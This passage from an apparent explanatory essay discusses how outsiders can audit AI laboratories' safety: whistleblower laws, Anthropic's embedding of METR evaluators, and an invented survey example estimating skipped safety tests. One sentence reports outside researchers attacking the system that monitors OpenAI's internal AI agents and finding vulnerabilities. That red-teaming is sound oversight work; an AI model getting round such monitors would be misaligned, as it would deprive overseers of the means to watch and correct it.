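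The federal bill has not passed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September and it was still pending on November 5. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not finished that bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced.

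The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that act. However, the directive does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it may do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists or private evaluators as recipients of protected reports. A surveyor should therefore not promise staff legal protection for their answers, and should get the laboratory to promise in writing not to retaliate. Even a perfect law, like a promise of confidentiality, would help only employees who recognize a danger but are afraid to mention it.

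### Put outside evaluators inside the laboratory

Outsiders may notice what staff have stopped seeing. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI laboratories, and that OpenAI promised a similar approach. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

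Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. These terms are better than those of METR's earlier review, which Anthropic had the right to block. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Private interviews matter most for getting candid accounts from employees. METR has asked AI developers to allow them. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, but that doesn't guarantee privacy.

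A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. He said that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, get teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about documents and test results, but six people can do a lot of interviews. If each held two a week, they would speak to about 600 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees in a year. If ten employees knew about a hidden hazard and METR chose whom to interview at random, it would have about a 70% chance of interviewing at least one of them, though that employee would still have to mention the hazard.

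The evaluators could also grow attached to the laboratory. Bauer's auditors favored clients they had never worked with, so sending in new evaluators every year might not be enough. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, but six people with Anthropic desks and laptops could come to identify with Anthropic even if it doesn't pay them. METR could have colleagues who work elsewhere check the evaluators' conclusions. Another weakness is that the laboratories choose their evaluators, who may hope to be invited back.

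Little is known yet about what the new access has achieved. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had reviewed such reports before it had this access. At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts this work toward its promise.

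### A survey of 200 staff

Suppose an outside surveyor asks all 200 employees of a small laboratory whether they saw anyone skip or shorten a required safety test in the past six months. She also asks the 20 people who left in the past year about their last six months there. All the figures are invented.

| | People | Answered | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
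| Other staff | 100 | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Former employees | 20 | 15 | 9 (60%) |

Of the 120 current employees who answered, 24 (20%) said yes. But technical staff are half of the workforce and only a third of those who answered. Weighting each group by its share of the workforce raises the figure to 25%, and including former employees raises it to 28%. Both adjustments assume that people who didn't answer had seen as much as those in the same group who did.

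Without that assumption, she can only say that the share of current staff who saw a skipped test is between 12% (if none of the 80 silent employees saw one) and 52% (if all of them did). She could narrow this range by persuading a random sample of the 80 to answer by phone.

Loyalty is harder to allow for. Suppose she divides each group of respondents in half by identification score.

| | Strong identification, said yes | Weak identification, said yes |
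|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Other staff | 2 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

If the weakly attached employees' answers are accurate and hold for the whole staff, the overall share is 35%. If the strongly attached employees' answers do, it is 15%. Both groups could also be accurately reporting different experiences, since seeing tests skipped may have weakened some employees' attachment. Neither figure is a firm limit, because everyone might be holding something back. The gap of 30 percentage points between the two technical groups has a margin of error of about 29 points, because each group has only 20 people.

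The surveyor could make the same comparison between employees with large and small shareholdings. She shouldn't add the two corrections together, though, because many of the employees with large shareholdings would also be in the loyal group.

Checking employees' accounts against records allows firmer conclusions. Suppose the 24 employees who said yes describe 11 separate incidents, and the surveyor confirms all of them from the test files. The laboratory's own log lists eight incidents, six of which are among the 11, so there were at least 13. Staff mentioned six of the eight logged incidents, or three quarters. If they mentioned the same share of all incidents, the total is about 15, including those missing from both sources. The total would be higher if staff kept quiet about the same incidents that managers left out of the log, and shared loyalty could well lead both groups to do this.

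She could then report that staff skipped or shortened at least 13 required tests in six months and that at least five of these lapses are missing from the laboratory's log. Perhaps a quarter of current staff saw this happen, but the true share could be half or twice that, and she can't say how much loyalty affected the answers. To judge how serious the problem is, she would also need to know how many tests the laboratory was supposed to run and what the skipped ones were meant to detect.
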